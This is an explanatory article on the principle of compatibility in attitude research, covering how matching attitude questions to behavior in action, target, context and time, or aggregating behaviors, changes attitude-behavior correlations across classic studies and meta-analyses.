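# The principle of compatibility and the aggregation of behavioral measures

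## Why general attitudes seemed not to predict behavior

Under the principle of compatibility, a rule of measurement in social psychology, answers to an attitude question predict behavior only when the question and the behavioral measure concern the same subject at the same level of generality. A researcher who wants to know which students will attend a religious service next Sunday should ask how they feel about attending that service, rather than how they feel about religion. Researchers can also achieve this match through aggregation, by keeping the broad question about religion and combining many religious acts, such as praying, donating and attending services, into one score. The social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein developed both ideas in the 1970s, when some of their colleagues doubted that attitudes had much to do with behavior.

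### Attitudes, criteria and correlations

In *Attitudes*, Tormala and Rucker (2025) define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of a target, which can be nearly anything, such as a candidate, a painting or a new law. The evaluation may be favorable, unfavorable or neutral, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate the target on scales such as good to bad.

People can hold attitudes toward nearly anything, including their own actions. In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues therefore distinguish attitudes toward objects (Yosemite National Park, Congress, an ethnic group) from attitudes toward a behavior (visiting Yosemite, hiring a member of that group). The two can differ in the same person without that person being confused. As Tormala and Rucker point out, the drive, the crowds and the cost all affect whether a visit to Yosemite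 appeals to someone, but they have nothing to do with how much that person likes the park.

A behavior measure is any record of what people did, such as an observer's count, a signature on a form or the person's own later report. When researchers try to predict that record from an attitude, they call it the criterion. The criterion can be an odd match for the attitude. In 1963 Himelstein and Moore measured white participants' attitudes toward Black Americans and used them to predict whether each participant would sign a petition for longer library hours after watching a Black or a white person sign it or refuse.

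Researchers mostly express the success of such a prediction as a correlation coefficient, written *r*, which runs from −1 through 0 to +1. It describes differences between people. A high positive value means that those who are more favorable than the average person also tend to be those who act more than the average person. Suppose that five people rate their attitude toward religion from 1 to 5, and that someone counts the services they attend in two months:

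| Person | Attitude | Services in March | Services in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cara | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dan | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Eve | 5 | 4 | 2 |

To find *r*, take each person's distance from the average attitude (3) and multiply it by the same person's distance from the average attendance (2). Add up the five products. Then divide by a number that puts the result on the scale from −1 to +1:

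*r* = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the attitude, y is the attendance, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The products add up to 9 for March and 3 for April, and the divisor is 10 in both months, so *r* is .90 for March and .30 for April. The group attended ten services in each month, and only how often each person went changed. If all five people had gone two more times in April, *r* would still be .30, because everyone's distance from the average would stay the same. A correlation therefore shows only whether the people who score high on one measure also score high on the other, not whether people do a thing as often as they say they do.

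If attitude and behavior correlate at .30, only 9 percent of the variance in behavior (the average squared distance from the mean) is associated with differences in attitude, because .30 squared is .09. The other 91 percent is associated with everything else. If half of a population holds a favorable attitude and half performs some act, then at *r* = .30, 65 percent of the favorable people perform it and 35 percent of the unfavorable people do. That difference would help a charity decide whom to write to, but it is much less help in predicting what one particular person will do. Anyone who predicts that the favorable people will act and the others will not is wrong 35 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

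### Corey's classroom and Wicker's review

In 1937 the psychologist Stephen Corey tried to predict cheating. He measured college students' attitudes toward cheating at the start of a semester and then let them score their own tests, which gave them several chances to cheat. The correlation between attitude and cheating was .02, as Armitage and Christian (2003), in *From Attitudes to Behaviour*, report, so the questionnaire gave him practically no idea of who would cheat. He could not easily blame random error in the attitude scores either, since his scale was a highly reliable one. (Cheating is not hopeless ground for attitude research, though: *Classroom Cheating* (1971), with 193 undergraduates and three chances to cheat, found attitudes and behavior largely consistent.)

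By the late 1960s, at least 45 studies had compared what people said on an attitude measure with what they then did. For example, researchers had tried to predict absenteeism from job satisfaction, and attendance at union meetings from attitudes toward unions. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies. The average correlation, by Armitage and Christian's account, was about .15, or roughly 2 percent of the variance, and few correlations rose above .30. Wicker concluded that attitudes were more likely to be "unrelated or only slightly related to overt behaviors" than closely related to them. He also questioned whether people have stable underlying attitudes that guide both what they say and what they do.

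That last step was a large one, and the evidence for it was weaker than the averages suggest. Herbert Kelman objected in 1974 that Wicker had concentrated on experiments and neglected surveys, where the relation was much stronger. Howard Schuman and Michael Johnson, reviewing the field in *Attitudes and behavior* in 1976, found that most studies did show a positive relation, though one too small for attitude answers to replace a measure of the behavior itself. Much later, Kraus pooled 88 studies and found a mean correlation of .38, or about 14 percent of the variance. Only some of those studies measured attitude and behavior at the same level of specificity, so .38 is not a good estimate of the correlation between general attitudes and single acts. It does rule out the view that attitudes have no bearing on action. Researchers still had to explain why the relation was so often weak and why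 its strength varied so much between studies.

One explanation was that people had hidden their real attitudes. If so, disguised questionnaires and bodily measures such as sweating or pupil size ought to have predicted behavior better than plain questions. Few researchers checked, and according to Ajzen and colleagues, those who did found that plain questions predicted better. Another explanation was that attitude scales measured only people's feelings and missed their beliefs and their readiness to act. In 1969 Thomas Ostrom built a separate scale for each of the three, all about the church. Their correlations with attendance, donations and time spent in meditation were still low, with a median of .19. Two years later Kothandapani built the same kinds of scale for birth control, and their median correlation with contraceptive use was .68.

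Ajzen and colleagues attributed the gap to what Ostrom and Kothandapani had asked about. Ostrom asked about the church, while Kothandapani asked about using birth control, the behavior he wanted to predict. The comparison is only suggestive, since the studies also differed in topic and participants, but it gave reason to suspect a poor match between the question and the behavior rather than dishonest or incomplete answers.

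### Evaluative and literal inconsistency

The claim that people don't act on their attitudes can mean two different things. Ajzen and colleagues, who credit the distinction to Schuman and Johnson, call these evaluative inconsistency and literal inconsistency. In evaluative inconsistency, a general attitude fails to predict a particular act toward its object. In literal inconsistency, people fail to do what they said they would do.

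The usual example of evaluative inconsistency is a 1958 study by Melvin DeFleur and Frank Westie, which Festinger (1964) describes in *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*. DeFleur and Westie measured the attitudes of 250 college students toward Black Americans, then chose 23 students from the most prejudiced quarter and 23 from the least prejudiced quarter, matching the two groups on several other variables. Each student received a form authorizing the use of a photograph of himself or herself with a Black person of the opposite sex. The student could refuse altogether or permit anything from limited use in laboratory experiments to use in a nationwide publicity campaign.

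Among the prejudiced students, 5 of 23 agreed to more than the average level of use, compared with 14 of 23 unprejudiced students. These counts give a correlation of about .40, and Festinger called the relation small but highly significant statistically. The study was therefore not the plain failure that later writers often call it, though Ajzen and colleagues also write that the attitudes "failed to predict" willingness to pose. The correlation is inflated, however, because DeFleur and Westie left out the middle half of the students, whose scores would have been harder to tell apart. Even between the extremes, 14 of the 46 students did not act as their attitudes would have suggested.

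None of those 14 had contradicted themselves. The questionnaire had measured how they felt about Black Americans, but not how they would feel about such a photograph. A student without prejudice might hate being photographed, or fear their family's reaction to a publicity campaign. Such reasons affect willingness to pose for the photograph but have little to do with the general attitude.

Literal inconsistency is a different problem, and its standard example comes from the sociologist Richard LaPiere's 1934 account of traveling with a Chinese couple. Nearly all the innkeepers and restaurant owners they visited served the couple, but nearly all who answered his letter afterwards wrote that they would not accept Chinese guests. LaPiere took those replies as expressions of attitude. Ajzen and colleagues treat them as statements of intention, since the letter asked about the act itself.

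Most of the failures in Wicker's review were evaluative. Corey's was too, because his students gave their opinion of cheating but did not say whether they would alter their own scores in his course that semester. It is an imperfect fit, since cheating is a kind of action.

### Two remedies, and two names for one of them

When attitudes toward religion barely predict who attends a service next Sunday, a researcher can change either measure. One remedy is to match the question to the act in action, target, context and time, by asking about attending a service next Sunday. The other is to keep the general question about religion and combine records of many different religious acts into one measure of behavior. Ajzen and colleagues regard this second remedy as a special case of matching, because it pairs a broad attitude with an equally broad measure of behavior. The narrow question is better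 for predicting Sunday's attendance, though it may reveal little about who prays or gives money. The combined score is more useful for learning how religious people's behavior is overall, but it does not show who will attend on Sunday. Neither remedy was designed for cases in which people say one thing about a specific act and then do the opposite.

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, called the match between measures of attitude and behavior "correspondence". Ajzen switched to "compatibility" in 1988, and Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, used both terms for the same idea, writing that measures must "correspond to" the behavior, with a reference to 1977, or "be compatible with" it, with a reference to 1988. Armitage and Christian still wrote of a "principle of correspondence" in 2003. The older term is more confusing because psychologists, including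 Tormala and Rucker, also use "attitude-behavior correspondence" to mean how closely people's behavior follows their attitudes. That is the result a researcher hopes to find, whereas correspondence between the measures depends on how the researcher words the questions and records the acts.

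## Matching action, target, context and time

To judge whether two measures are compatible, a researcher describes the behavior by its action, target, context and time. Ajzen and colleagues give the example of a continuing education course. Enrolling is the action, the course is the target, the community college that offers it is the context, and the next enrollment period is the time. To predict who will enroll, the researcher should ask people how they feel about enrolling in that course at that college the next time it runs. Asking for their opinion of adult education or of the college would not match the behavior on all four elements.

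A researcher can also define an element broadly or leave it open. Suppose city officials want to know which residents will take a continuing education course in the next 12 months, no matter where. The action and target stay the same, but the time widens from one enrollment period to a year, and the context is left open, since a course at the public library now counts as much as one at the college. The attitude question has to change in the same two ways, so residents say how they feel about enrolling in a continuing education course in the next 12 months. The action and target can be broadened too. Instead of studying only enrollment, the officials could study any way of supporting adult education, from taking a course to voting for a larger budget.

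A researcher can leave an element open in a question by not mentioning it. Leaving it open in the record of behavior takes more work, because every act happens at a particular place and time. A researcher who notes who came to one church on one Sunday has recorded attendance only at that service, even if the measure has a broader label. The researcher would have to count attendance over many weeks to leave the time open, and record many kinds of act to leave the action open.

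Early attitude researchers often overlooked the need to match their measures of attitude and behavior. According to Ajzen and colleagues, they typically used a scale for a broad subject such as racial prejudice, then chose a single, easily observed act and assumed it represented the whole subject. In Himelstein and Moore's study, for example, the target of the attitude scale was Black Americans, but the target of the behavior was a petition about library hours. Race was only part of the context, through the race of the person who had just signed or refused, so a participant might have signed because the library closed too early.

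### From religion to next Sunday at 10

The table below pairs a record of behavior with a matching attitude question at each level, from religion in general to one service on one morning.

| Subject | What is new at this level | Record of behavior | Matching question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | A broad target, with everything else open | A score that combines many religious acts, such as praying, giving money and reading scripture, over a long period | How good or bad is religion? |
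| Worship services | A narrower target | A score that combines many acts toward services, such as attending them, singing at them and bringing friends | How good or bad are worship services? |
| Attending worship services | One action | How often the person attends any service anywhere, over a long period | How good or bad is it for you to attend worship services? |
| Attending worship services at my church in the next 12 months | One context and a limit on the time | How often the person attends services there in those 12 months | How good or bad would it be for you to attend worship services at your church over the next 12 months? |
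| Attending my church's worship service next Sunday at 10 | One occasion | Whether the person is there | How good or bad would it be for you to attend your church's worship service next Sunday at 10? |

A researcher can work at any of these levels, as long as the question and the record of behavior are at the same level. A common mistake is to ask about religion in general and then record who attends church on Sunday. The opposite mistake is to ask about one service and then record religious behavior over a year. A devout woman who has promised to visit her sister next weekend may think it a bad idea to attend on Sunday at 10, and her answer would give a misleading picture of her religious life over the year. Compatibility is therefore different from specificity, and a broad question can be the right one if the record of behavior is equally broad.

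Psychologists have also measured attitudes much more general than those toward religion. Ajzen and colleagues describe work by Hepler and Albarracín, who measured whether people tend to like or dislike things in general. They averaged participants' ratings of many unrelated things, narrowing an initial set of 200 to a 16-item scale that included taxidermy, politics and soccer. In two later experiments, participants' scores predicted how many everyday activities, such as working, traveling and personal care, they reported doing. Neither the attitude score nor the count of activities was tied to a particular target, context or time.

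### How to write a matched question

The safest procedure is to decide first how behavior will be measured, then specify the same action, target, context and time in the attitude question. Terry and O'Leary did this in a 1995 study that asked people how they felt about exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, over the next two weeks. Two weeks later they asked the same people whether they had done so, and the correlation between attitude and reported behavior was .53. They left the context open both times, so running in a park and working out at a gym both counted.

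Length and frequency matter because they change what people are evaluating. Someone may like exercise and look forward to a weekly run, but dread having to run three times a week. If Terry and O'Leary had asked only about "exercise", this person would have given a favorable answer and then rarely exercised during the two weeks.

The question should also be about the respondent's own action and call for an evaluation of it. A man can believe that churchgoing is good for teenagers without wanting to go himself. "How good or bad would it be for you to attend?" measures an attitude toward the behavior, whereas "Will you attend?" measures an intention. An intention can match the act in all four elements, as the intentions in LaPiere's letters roughly did, and still differ from the attitude, because a person can intend to do something unpleasant, such as going to the dentist.

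When people are choosing between two actions, the researcher should mention the alternative. In a 1983 study, Manstead, Proffitt and Smart asked women near the end of pregnancy about breast feeding as opposed to bottle feeding. Six weeks after the birth, each woman reported how she had fed the baby, and these reports correlated .67 with the earlier answers. A woman who approves of breast feeding may approve of bottle feeding even more, and a question about breast feeding alone would not show this.

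Even a well-matched question may predict behavior only moderately well. McMillan and Conner measured people's attitudes toward using LSD, amphetamines, cannabis and ecstasy over the next six months, and later asked how often they had used each drug in that time. The correlations ranged from .35 to .58 across the four drugs, and at .35, differences in attitude account for only about 12 percent of the variance in use. Godin and colleagues found a correlation of .45 between attitudes toward vigorous physical activity and how often people said they took part in it. The participants in all these studies reported their own behavior, so a wish to look consistent or a tendency to remember their behavior favorably may have raised the correlations. The correlations are still higher than most of those Wicker found.

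Some psychologists have looked for forms of compatibility beyond the original four elements of action, target, context and time. Paulson and colleagues found in 2012 that when people had passive behaviors in mind as they reported their attitudes, their answers predicted passive behavior better than active behavior, and the reverse held for active behaviors. Others have distinguished attitudes based on feelings from attitudes based on practical considerations. Attitude reports based on feelings predict people's choice of dessert better than their choice of computer. So two questions can match on all four elements and still differ in how well they predict behavior. Ajzen and colleagues are cautious about these additions and want to see whether they help anyone change behavior.

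### Why attitudes toward an act predict better

In 1931 Louis Thurstone, who developed one of the first methods for measuring attitudes, wrote that two men might feel equally favorable toward something but express that feeling through quite different actions. Ajzen and colleagues apply his point to the church: one person gives money, and another who likes the church just as much gives time. This can happen because people's attitude toward the church depends on their beliefs about it, while their attitude toward giving it money depends on what they believe will happen if they give, and some of those consequences have little to do with the church.

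Psychologists often write this as an expectancy-value model, in which an attitude depends on a sum of beliefs:

*A* = Σ *b*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

Here *A* is the attitude toward the act, *b*ᵢ is how likely the person thinks consequence *i* is, and *e*ᵢ is how good or bad that consequence would be. Suppose that Fay and Gus have the same favorable attitude toward their church, which needs a new roof. Members can give $500 or work on the roof for four Saturdays. Gus has little money and Fay has a job on Saturdays. In the made-up numbers below, likelihoods run from 0 to 1 and evaluations from −3 to +3:

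| Act | Consequence | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving $500 | The church gets its roof | .9 × 2 = 1.8 | .9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| | I fall behind on the rent | .1 × (−3) = −0.3 | .8 × (−3) = −2.4 |
| | **Attitude toward giving** | **1.5** | **−0.6** |
| Working four Saturdays | The church gets its roof | .9 × 2 = 1.8 | .9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| | I lose wages that I need | .8 × (−3) = −2.4 | .1 × (−3) = −0.3 |
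| | **Attitude toward working** | **−0.6** | **1.5** |

Fay gives money to the church and Gus brings his tools. A researcher could not use a better questionnaire about the church to predict who will do which, because their honest answers would be the same. If the researcher recorded only donations, Gus would seem not to act on his attitude, although he has spent four Saturdays working on the roof.

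The general attitude still has some influence. Fay and Gus both think a new roof would be good partly because they like the church. If Gus disliked the church, he might rate the new roof at 0, and his attitude toward working on it would fall from 1.5 to −0.3. In Russell Fazio's MODE model ("motivation and opportunity as determinants"), a general attitude that comes to mind also directs people's attention toward the good or bad qualities of its object, which affects how they feel about acting toward it. Fazio and Williams tested part of the model before the 1984 presidential election by measuring how people felt about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale and how quickly they answered. Attitudes predicted votes better among people who had answered quickly. Everyone had rated the same two candidates, so the wording of the question cannot explain this difference.

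The objection that matching makes prediction almost trivial has some merit. People who think it would be good to attend next Sunday at 10 are of course more likely to attend, and a researcher who learns this has learned little about religion. The early researchers hoped that one attitude would explain a whole range of actions, but with matched questions they need a new question for every act. Still, matched attitudes don't predict behavior by definition, as the drug study's .35 shows. The beliefs behind the answers are also useful. If the church knows that Gus is worried about rent, it can ask him to give time on Saturdays instead of money.

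### Ajzen and Fishbein's review

In 1977, Ajzen and Fishbein tested the principle against published studies. They described the attitudes and behaviors in these studies by target, action, context and time, and checked whether the two corresponded. They concluded that attitudes and behavior are strongly related only when at least the target and action correspond closely. Ajzen and colleagues later reported that the correlations in the mismatched studies were very low and usually not statistically significant.

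This conclusion is narrower than the principle itself, under which all four elements should match. Target and action may usually matter most. Among other questions, Kothandapani asked respondents whether birth control would help them postpone childbirth, without mentioning a place or date, and his scales still predicted contraceptive use well. People who use contraception tend to do so repeatedly, so the date may make little difference. It matters more for attendance at a single church service, which a believer may miss because of a cold. The 1977 conclusion therefore sets a minimum, and researchers studying a one-time act would be wise to match context and time as well.

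Ajzen and colleagues report a correlation of .83 between how compatible the measures were and how strong the relation between attitude and behavior was. This correlation compares studies, whereas those in the previous section compared people. It shows that studies with better-matched measures tended to find stronger relations, but not how strong those relations were or how much matching helped. Suppose that three studies have compatibility scores of 0, 1 and 2, and that their attitude-behavior correlations are .05, .10 and .15. The correlation between compatibility and strength would be a perfect 1.00, though all three attitudes would barely predict behavior. It would also be 1.00 if the three attitude-behavior correlations were .05, .35 and .65. To see how much matching helps, one has to compare the attitude-behavior correlations themselves.

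The .83 also depends on how the reviewers classified each study, and some studies are hard to classify. In Corey's study of cheating, the question and the behavior match in action but not in context or time. A reviewer could reasonably count the study as a match, which makes its near-zero correlation evidence against the principle, or as a mismatch, which makes it evidence in favor. Ajzen and Fishbein were testing their own hypothesis against published results, and anyone in that position may find it easier to see a mismatch in a study that found a weak correlation. The best protection is to have several people classify the measures without seeing the results, and to check whether they agree.

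Even with perfect classification, the matched and mismatched studies could have differed in other ways. People who answer questions about using birth control probably have more experience with the subject, and more at stake, than students who fill in a scale about a racial group. Experience alone can greatly affect how closely attitudes correlate with behavior. In 1977 Regan and Fazio introduced people to five types of puzzle. Some participants worked on sample puzzles, while others only read descriptions and saw solved examples. Everyone then rated how interesting each type was and had 15 minutes to play with whichever they liked. Interest correlated .51 and .54 with two measures of what participants chose to play among those who had tried the puzzles, and .22 and .20 among the others. The questions and behaviors were the same in both groups, so compatibility could not have produced the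 difference.

Kraus, in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, found similar effects across the research literature. Attitudes predicted behavior better when people were certain of them, held them steadily, could call them to mind easily, had consistent thoughts and feelings about the object, or had direct experience of it. The average size of these effects was *q* = .39. The statistic *q* is the difference between two correlations after a transformation that stretches the scale near 1:

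*q* = *z*₁ − *z*₂, where *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

If one group's attitudes correlate .20 with behavior, a *q* of .39 puts the other group's correlation at about .53. That difference is big enough to raise one of Wicker's low correlations to a respectable level without changing the wording of the question. If matched studies more often involved people with direct experience, some of the .83 is due to that experience.

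The behaviors could also have differed. In 2005, Wallace and colleagues analyzed 466 results and found that attitudes and behavior were less closely related when an act was difficult and when people were under more social pressure to perform it. Attitudes also predict behavior better for some subjects, such as drug use, than for others, such as altruism. A reviewer who compares a study of church donations with a study of contraceptive use is comparing all of these factors at once.

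Some evidence also contradicts the claim that strong relations appear *only* when the measures match closely. In 1982 Sivacek and Crano asked college students what they thought of a proposal to require a comprehensive exam for graduation, then gave them chances to sign a petition against it and to volunteer for the campaign. Attitudes correlated with the individual acts at .24 to .42 among the third of students whom the exam would affect least, and at .60 to .74 among the third whom it would affect most. The correlations in the second group were strong even though the students had rated the exam, not the acts of signing or volunteering. A defender of the principle could reply that signing a petition opposes the exam so directly that the two measures nearly match. But accepting that reply after seeing the correlations makes the principle very hard to refute.

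To find out how much the wording contributes, researchers need to keep the people and the behavior the same and change only the attitude question. By 1995 Kraus had found eight studies that did so.

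## Experiments that change the question and keep the behavior

In these eight studies, people's attitudes toward the act itself correlated .54 with what they did, while their general attitudes correlated only .13. Ajzen and colleagues, who report these figures, consider the comparison the most compelling support for the principle. In a population split evenly in both attitude and behavior, predictions of behavior from attitude would be wrong 23 percent of the time at a correlation of .54 and more than 43 percent of the time at .13. On the *q* scale the difference is .47, somewhat larger than the average of .39 that Kraus found for factors such as certainty and direct experience.

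Schulze and Wittmann (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Theory of Reasoned Action*, object that Kraus could draw on only 8 of his 88 studies for this comparison. The .13 also depends on which general questions the researchers chose. Attitudes toward health would probably predict flossing less well than attitudes toward dental care, so matching would look more valuable if the general question were about health. To find out what each part of the match contributes, researchers have to ask the same people several increasingly specific questions and compare all the answers with one behavior.

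### From birth control to taking the pill

Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, did this with 244 married women in a Midwestern urban area. They drew a random sample from several subgroups of the population, instead of relying on students, and surveyed the women three times over two years. One of the behaviors they studied was using oral contraceptives. Their four attitude measures gave these correlations with it:

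| Attitude toward | What is new in the question | Correlation with pill use | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control | A broad target | .08 | under 1% |
| Birth control pills | A narrower target | .32 | 10% |
| Using birth control pills | The action | .53 | 28% |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | The time | .57 | 32% |

A woman's approval of birth control barely predicted whether she took the pill (a correlation of .08). A woman who approved might use a diaphragm or be trying to have a baby. The correlation may also have been low because nearly all the women approved of birth control, and answers that hardly differ can't predict much. Asking about the pill specified the method, and asking about *using* it also brought in the woman's own circumstances, such as side effects or the wish for another child.

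Specifying the two-year period added only .04 to the correlation, which fits Ajzen and Fishbein's conclusion about target and action. The table also shows that the gain from a full match depends on the comparison question. The gain is .49 over the question about birth control and .25 over the question about the pill.

Davidson and Jaccard had found a similar pattern earlier, in a survey of 270 married women reported in *Population psychology*. They tried to explain the women's intentions to have two children, to have a child in the next two years and to use the pill. The less closely the attitude question matched the intention in specificity, the lower the correlation between the two.

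Researchers in other fields have also compared general and specific attitudes as predictors of the same behavior. In 1974, Weigel, Vernon and Tognacci gave 113 people four attitude scales, covering the importance of a pure environment, pollution, conservation and the Sierra Club, an American conservation organization. Five months later they gave them a chance to support the club in several ways, some more demanding than others. Attitudes toward the club predicted this support much better than attitudes toward a pure environment. The club scale had the same target as the behavior but did not mention specific actions such as joining or volunteering. It could still predict well because Weigel and his colleagues recorded several kinds of support, which fits a scale about the club as a whole.

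In 1976, Heberlein and Black compared purchases of lead-free gasoline with attitudes that ranged from general concern for the environment to a sense of personal obligation to buy lead-free gasoline. Again, prediction improved as the questions became more specific to the purchase. But the most specific question also measured a different kind of attitude, because feeling obliged to buy something is different from liking it or thinking it good. Part of the improvement may therefore be due to the obligation.

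### When people report their own behavior

Many studies of matched questions use questionnaires to measure both the attitude and the behavior, often in nearly the same words, so critics can reasonably suspect that some of the correlation comes from the shared format.

One reply is that the report of behavior stays the same in these comparisons. If people were just trying to look consistent, their answers about birth control in general should also have risen and fallen with their reports of pill use, and they did not. This reply is only partly convincing, because it is easier to be consistent when both questions contain the words "using birth control pills". The wish to look consistent could therefore raise the correlation more for the matched question than for the general one.

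Stronger evidence comes from studies that measure behavior separately, rather than as another answer to the same researcher, such as those of support for the Sierra Club and purchases of gasoline. Schwartz (1978), in *Temporal Instability as a Moderator of the Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, took particular care to separate the questionnaire from the behavior. His research assistants gave students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem a questionnaire on social issues, presented as the work of education researchers. One question asked how much moral obligation the students would feel to agree if an institute for the blind asked them to read to blind pupils a few times a week. Schwartz added the answers to this question and six others about similar acts, such as collecting clothes for the needy, into an index of general altruism.

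Months later, the director of the Jewish Institute for the Blind wrote to the students, asked them to come and read to a pupil, and enclosed a stamped postcard for their reply. Schwartz scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 4 for an offer to come regularly, and counted silence as a refusal. The questions about altruism had made up about a tenth of the questionnaire, and nothing connected its sponsors with the institute. These were the correlations with the students' replies:

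| Students | Delay between answer and letter | Question about blind pupils | Index of general altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 who answered once | 3 months | .47 | .04 |
| 59 who answered once | 6 months | .13 | .14 |
| 141 who answered twice, later answers | 3 months | .26 | .09 |
| The same 141, earlier answers | 6 months | .13 | .10 |

At three months, the matched question predicted better in both groups, although the students had no obvious reason to make their postcards agree with a questionnaire from someone else. It is hard to tell how much better from so few people. In a sample of 51, a correlation of .47 is compatible with a true value between about .22 and .66, and the larger group's .26 may be closer to it.

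The objection about format still partly applies. The postcards recorded only promises to come, and the institute did not contact the volunteers systematically enough for Schwartz to learn who actually came. Only 17 percent of the students had offered to come, so agreeing was not automatic, but some volunteers may have found it easier to fill in the card than to give up an afternoon.

Schwartz's design also helps with the problem that behavior can produce attitudes. Women who already take the pill, for example, may approve of taking it because they do. Schwartz chose an act that the students had not performed before, so they could not have inferred their attitude from past tutoring. He could not rule out that the questionnaire itself influenced their replies. Students who had filled it in averaged 1.64 to 1.75 for their replies, depending on the group, compared with 1.26 among 35 students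 who had never seen it. The difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

### What delay does to a matched question

The time element is easy to confuse with delay, which is the gap between answering the question and acting. A researcher can ask people in January about attending church on the second Sunday in June, then record who attends that day. The question and the behavior match in time, but by June some of those people will have moved away or quarreled with the minister.

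At six months, Schwartz's matched question had lost its advantage over the general index. Its correlation with the replies was .13 in both groups, while the general index's correlations were .14 and .10.

The noisiness of a single question doesn't seem to explain the weak correlation, since it should have weakened the correlation at three months just as much. Schwartz also combined the two answers from students who had answered twice. If their attitudes had stayed the same and the answers differed only by random error, the combination should have predicted the replies better than either answer alone. The combination correlated .21 with the replies, less than the .26 for the later answers. Among the 68 students who had changed their answer, the earlier answer correlated .04 with the reply and the later one .32, which suggests that at least some of them had really changed their minds.

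The matched question best predicted the reply three months later among students whose general altruistic attitudes had changed least between the two questionnaires, with a correlation of .47. The correlation was .26 among students with moderately stable general attitudes and −.03 among those with the least stable ones. Schwartz's explanation is that people usually have no ready-made attitude toward reading to blind pupils. They form one from their broader values when they read the question, and form another when the letter arrives. If their values have stayed the same, the two attitudes are likely to be similar. On this account, general attitudes play a part in the reply, even though the general index by itself predicted hardly anything.

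A less interesting explanation is that conscientious students might give both steadier and more accurate answers. Schwartz tested this with questions on public policy. Students with stable policy opinions were no more predictable in their volunteering than the others, so careful answering is probably not the explanation. One weakness in his account is that stability on the matched question made no difference. However, his measure of that stability was crude, because 94 percent of the students either gave the same answer twice or moved by a single point.

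Other studies also found that delay weakens prediction. In Davidson and Jaccard's survey, the relations between attitudes and behavior were substantially weaker over two years than over one, and they were weaker among women whose attitudes had changed in the first year. Schwartz also cites work by Kelley and Mirer on the presidential elections from 1952 to 1964. Attitudes correctly predicted the votes of 85 percent of people on average. Among those who seemed torn or indifferent, the error rate rose by 4 percentage points each time the number of days from interview to election doubled.

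No single rule determines how long answers to a matched question remain useful for prediction. Answers to a question about the pill still predicted behavior well in a two-year study, but answers to one about reading to blind pupils had almost no predictive value after six months. Many of the married women in the first study probably had experience with contraception, whereas the students in the second had never tutored a blind child, and Schwartz expected attitudes toward such an unfamiliar act to be less stable.

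### Twenty-seven theses from the file drawer

Journals may be more willing to publish studies that find a strong relation, so a review of published work can overstate the evidence for a principle. Schulze and Wittmann avoided this problem by analyzing the raw data from 27 unpublished theses at a German university, with 4,499 respondents in all. The theses covered subjects such as abortion, health food, credit cards and moving to East Germany.

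Schulze and Wittmann also took more care with classification than earlier reviewers. Three psychology students studied a manual on the principle and then, without knowing the results, rated how well the measures in each thesis matched in action, target, context and time on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings of the match between attitude and intention agreed well, with a reliability of .86.

The results only mildly favored the principle, and Schulze and Wittmann called the explanatory effect of compatibility "somewhat low and disappointing". They tested seven links, such as those between attitudes and intentions and between beliefs and attitudes. All seven were stronger when the measures were better matched, but none of these effects reached statistical significance, and several were close to zero. For the link between attitude and intention, which came closest to significance, each additional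 point of compatibility was associated with a rise of .08 in the share of variance explained. Chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 6 percent of the time.

Schulze and Wittmann then made a simpler comparison between 19 theses in which the students had asked about an act, such as paying with credit cards, and 8 in which they had asked about an object, such as credit cards. Attitudes toward the act explained 38 percent of the variance in intentions (a correlation of about .62), and attitudes toward the object explained 17 percent (about .41). Because the 95 percent confidence intervals for the variance explained overlapped (32 to 44 percent for acts and 1 to 33 percent for objects), they concluded that the difference was not significant.

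That conclusion is too strict, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the estimates is significant. Calculated from the intervals, the difference of .21 is about 2.4 times its standard error, and most researchers would accept anything above 2. The calculation is rough because one group has only eight theses. Still, this comparison supports the principle better than Schulze and Wittmann allowed.

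It also has the same weakness as Ajzen and Fishbein's review, because different people answered about different subjects. Someone's opinion of the right of asylum may be further removed from any personal plan than an opinion about becoming a teacher. The theses may also have varied too little in compatibility for a good test, since Wittmann had encouraged the students to follow Ajzen and Fishbein's recommendations and badly mismatched measures were probably rare. Schulze and Wittmann left behavior out because only two of the theses had any results on it. Their disappointing results therefore count against the claim that compatibility matters equally at every step from beliefs to intentions, but have little bearing on Kraus's .54 and .13.

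### Is a matched attitude already an intention?

A critic who finds matching trivial can also argue that a fully matched attitude is practically an intention, and that researchers have therefore found only that people tend to do what they plan to do. Millar and Tesser, quoted by Schulze and Wittmann, wrote that the principle "is not very exciting from a psychological point of view".

In the theses, attitudes toward the act explained 38 percent of the variance in intentions. Some of the unexplained variance is measurement error. If 80 percent of the variance in each measure were free of random error, correcting for the error would raise the share explained to .38 / (.80 × .80), or about 59 percent. Attitudes and intentions would then overlap a great deal, but a sizable part of what people intend would still depend on other things, such as what their families expect of them.

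The survey of pill use suggests that about half of the total gain in correlation is open to the charge of triviality, at least for this behavior. Changing the question from birth control to the pill raised the correlation from .08 to .32. The question still didn't mention taking the pill, so this part of the gain cannot come from asking for something like a plan. Adding the action and the time raised the correlation from .32 to .57, and the critic has a better case against that part.

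Whatever the share, the objection doesn't count against using matched questions in practice. A clinic that wants to know how many women will need prescriptions should ask about using the pill, even if that advice seems obvious.

The principle is more limited as an explanation of behavior. Schwartz suggested that specific questions may well be poorer measures of a person's underlying attitudes than general ones. In his view, they predict better because people can take into account the circumstances of the act, such as how far away the institute is and whether they are free in the afternoon. On this view, a researcher who replaces a question about altruism with one about reading to blind pupils is measuring something other than altruism that is closer to the behavior.

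### Matching what people have in mind

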